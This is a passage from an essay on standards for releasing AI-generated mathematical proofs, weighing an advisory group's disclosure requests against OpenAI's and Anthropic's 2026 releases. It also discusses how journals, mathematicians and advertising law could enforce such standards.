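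A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them if they had wanted to meet academic standards. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's motives. But published advice is useful even if the company asked for it insincerely, because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it.

AGMAI collected opinions through a form on its website and received more than 600 replies in about a week. It asked specifically about the situation of OpenAI, which had many results but had published no details. According to AGMAI, "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations it then made. This shows that the recommendations had support beyond AGMAI's nine members, but not what most mathematicians think, because a plurality may be less than half and the respondents chose to fill in the form.

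### What AGMAI recommended

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) opens by asking developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is for developers that continue anyway, and asks them to release any significant results as soon as possible and to help people understand them, without directing that work.

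When a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, AGMAI wants the usual process: a preprint, peer review and talks. For results that nobody understands yet, it makes five requests:

1. **Citations and writing.** The developer should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
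2. **Repository.** Results should go promptly into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. The repository should give each paper a permanent identifier and record later changes, and ideally allow comments.
3. **Method.** For each result, the developer should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. AGMAI also encourages developers to publish the model's first drafts.
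4. **Formalization.** The developer should formalize proofs as far as possible and supply a challenge file for Comparator, the program that checks a proof against a trusted statement. If a full formalization would take too long, it should explain what is missing.
5. **Selection.** The developer should explain how it came to use AI on the problem. For a large release, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

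In a second stage, developers should pay for the work of understanding what their models produce, and pay more for important or complicated results. Existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures would decide who gets the funding, rather than the developers or AGMAI.

Meeting these requests would provide much of the missing evidence about the AI's share of the work and its success rate. It would provide less evidence about whether the Lean theorem matches the original problem. A challenge file makes that easier to check, but AGMAI doesn't ask the developer to name a person who has checked it.

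The second request also includes a plea not to treat results as "marketing vehicles", because this burdens mathematicians in ways the companies ignore. The plea would be difficult to follow literally, since a truthful announcement that a model has proved a famous conjecture promotes the model, even if the company only posts the paper. A developer could still keep theorems out of product launches and give specialists the papers before it tells reporters. OpenAI did neither in early September, when it mentioned old problems in the GPT-6 Astra launch and briefed the press about Navier–Stokes before posting the proof.

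### How two releases compare

The table compares these requests with OpenAI's October release and with Alpöge's release of the Riemann proof in November.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI, October release | Anthropic, Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Independent repository | No, OpenAI's own on GitHub | Unclear |
| Model name | Only "internal frontier model" | Claude, version unclear |
| Prompts | For 10 results | Unclear |
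| Reasoning summaries | For the same 10 results | Unclear |
| Time and cost | On average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Unclear |
| Formalization | 42% by 10 October, more promised | Complete |
| Failed attempts | About 4,000 problems tried in total | A failed attempt reported in August |
| Citations | Present, with gaps | No paper to contain them |
| Readable write-up | Papers of uneven quality | None at first |
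| Funding for understanding | Promised, details to follow | Unclear |

OpenAI's release was a big improvement on its 21 September announcement, which gave a number but no proofs. The company set up procedures for revising papers and citations, and said it was still looking for a community-run repository that met the group's guidelines.

The developer had only a week between the recommendations and the release, which reasonably excuses some of the gaps. Nobody could properly search the literature for hundreds of problems in that time. AGMAI had asked for both speed and careful scholarship, and a developer with 722 manuscripts could not provide both.

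OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, though it already had them. Dent reported that most results had needed only a single prompt, so publishing them should have been easy and taken little time. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its prompting methods from competitors, but it gave no such reason in its announcement.

OpenAI calls its ten summaries "reasoning traces". Leech and colleagues object to the name because each one summarises the model's attempts rather than recording them. AGMAI had asked only for a summary, so these are adequate for the ten results they cover, but the other results have none. AGMAI had also asked how the developer chose its problems and how many of its failures were on comparably hard ones. The total of 4,000 doesn't show either.

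OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could also have been better written. Dana Moshkovitz found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing" and the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked Astra what one important part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. OpenAI could have used Astra in the same way before the release, as AGMAI had recommended.

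The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's "central premise". The accusation is right about testing, because AGMAI had asked companies to stop trying advanced problems on internal models and OpenAI replied that it was important to continue. But OpenAI did follow AGMAI's request when it published the results its model had already produced, since AGMAI wanted developers to release such results as soon as possible.

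Hairer's fear of spin also had some basis. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results "on the recommendation of its advisory group". AGMAI doesn't belong to OpenAI, and the group had begun its advice by refusing to endorse the testing that produced the results. OpenAI's own post was more careful and called the group independent. If even a well-informed reader could misunderstand the group's role, many others probably thought that nine eminent mathematicians had approved the whole exercise.

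The Riemann release was excellent on formalization, and outsiders could confirm the theorem within a day, but it was much weaker on explanation. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the prompts, the time taken or the cost. AGMAI treats a result as an ordinary paper only if a mathematician fully understands it. In November no mathematician did, so the five requests apply.

Anthropic had disclosed more about its partial result on the same problem in August. Gusev and Bernal Neira report the opening request to the model, the number of ideas it generated, the number of agents it coordinated and its total output of about 31 million tokens. The company also stated plainly that the model had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. Developers can therefore disclose such details and admit that a model failed at its original task.

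Two more announcements about the same conjecture followed on 23 November. For a square table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two formulas still differ only in their signs, but computers can calculate the determinant quickly, while nobody knows a fast method for the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof and that OpenAI released its own later the same day. Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat higher minimum number of steps than OpenAI's.

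Both companies published papers this time, but each put its paper in its own GitHub repository. Neither had used an independent repository for this result, nearly two months after AGMAI had asked for one. The timing suggests that the companies were watching each other closely, which supports the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements.

### Who could enforce this?

AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any AI company. The Leiden working group says that mathematicians have an accepted role in universities and public policy, but none in the corporate decisions that increasingly affect their subject.

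Journals could refuse papers that lack prompts or a record of AI use, and the Leiden Declaration asks professional organisations to set such rules. Such rules would work well for academics, who need publications to get jobs. Developers need publications much less. OpenAI's results made headlines around the world without appearing in a journal. The Clay Mathematics Institute can withhold a Millennium Prize if nobody has explained the solution, but OpenAI had already said it would not claim the money.

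Mathematicians could also refuse to work for the companies, as members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise to do. A widespread refusal would hurt developers, who compete to hire mathematicians. But it is unlikely, because the companies offer high pay and interesting work while, as the Leiden working group acknowledges, universities are short of money and academic jobs are insecure.

Public embarrassment has worked faster than any of these. In October 2025, Kevin Weil deleted his post about ten "previously unsolved" problems after Thomas Bloom explained what GPT-5 had actually found. AGMAI's list could make such pressure more routine. A reporter who can't tell whether a proof is correct can still ask the company for the prompts and the number of failures, and report any refusal.

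### Advertising law

Existing advertising rules could apply to some claims about AI and mathematics. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Britain's advertising code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims.

Regulators have used such rules against exaggerated claims about AI, though none of the following cases concerned mathematics. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although a test on general text had found it 53% accurate, little better than tossing a coin. The Securities and Exchange Commission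 fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in 2024 for false statements about their use of AI.

A claim about mathematics could break the same rules. If Larkspur advertised a subscription by claiming that the model it was selling had solved ten open problems, when all ten solutions had already been published, Larkspur would have no reasonable basis for the claim. A regulator would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is harder for a theorem than for the accuracy of a detector that people buy to catch AI-written essays.

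These rules would not produce the disclosures that AGMAI wants. They require a company to have evidence but generally don't require it to publish that evidence, so Larkspur could keep its prompts and failures private as long as its advertisements were accurate and not misleading. The rules also suit results from internal models poorly, because customers can't buy those models. Investors might still rely on such results when valuing a company. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, so a materially false statement about what its internal models had proved could violate securities law.
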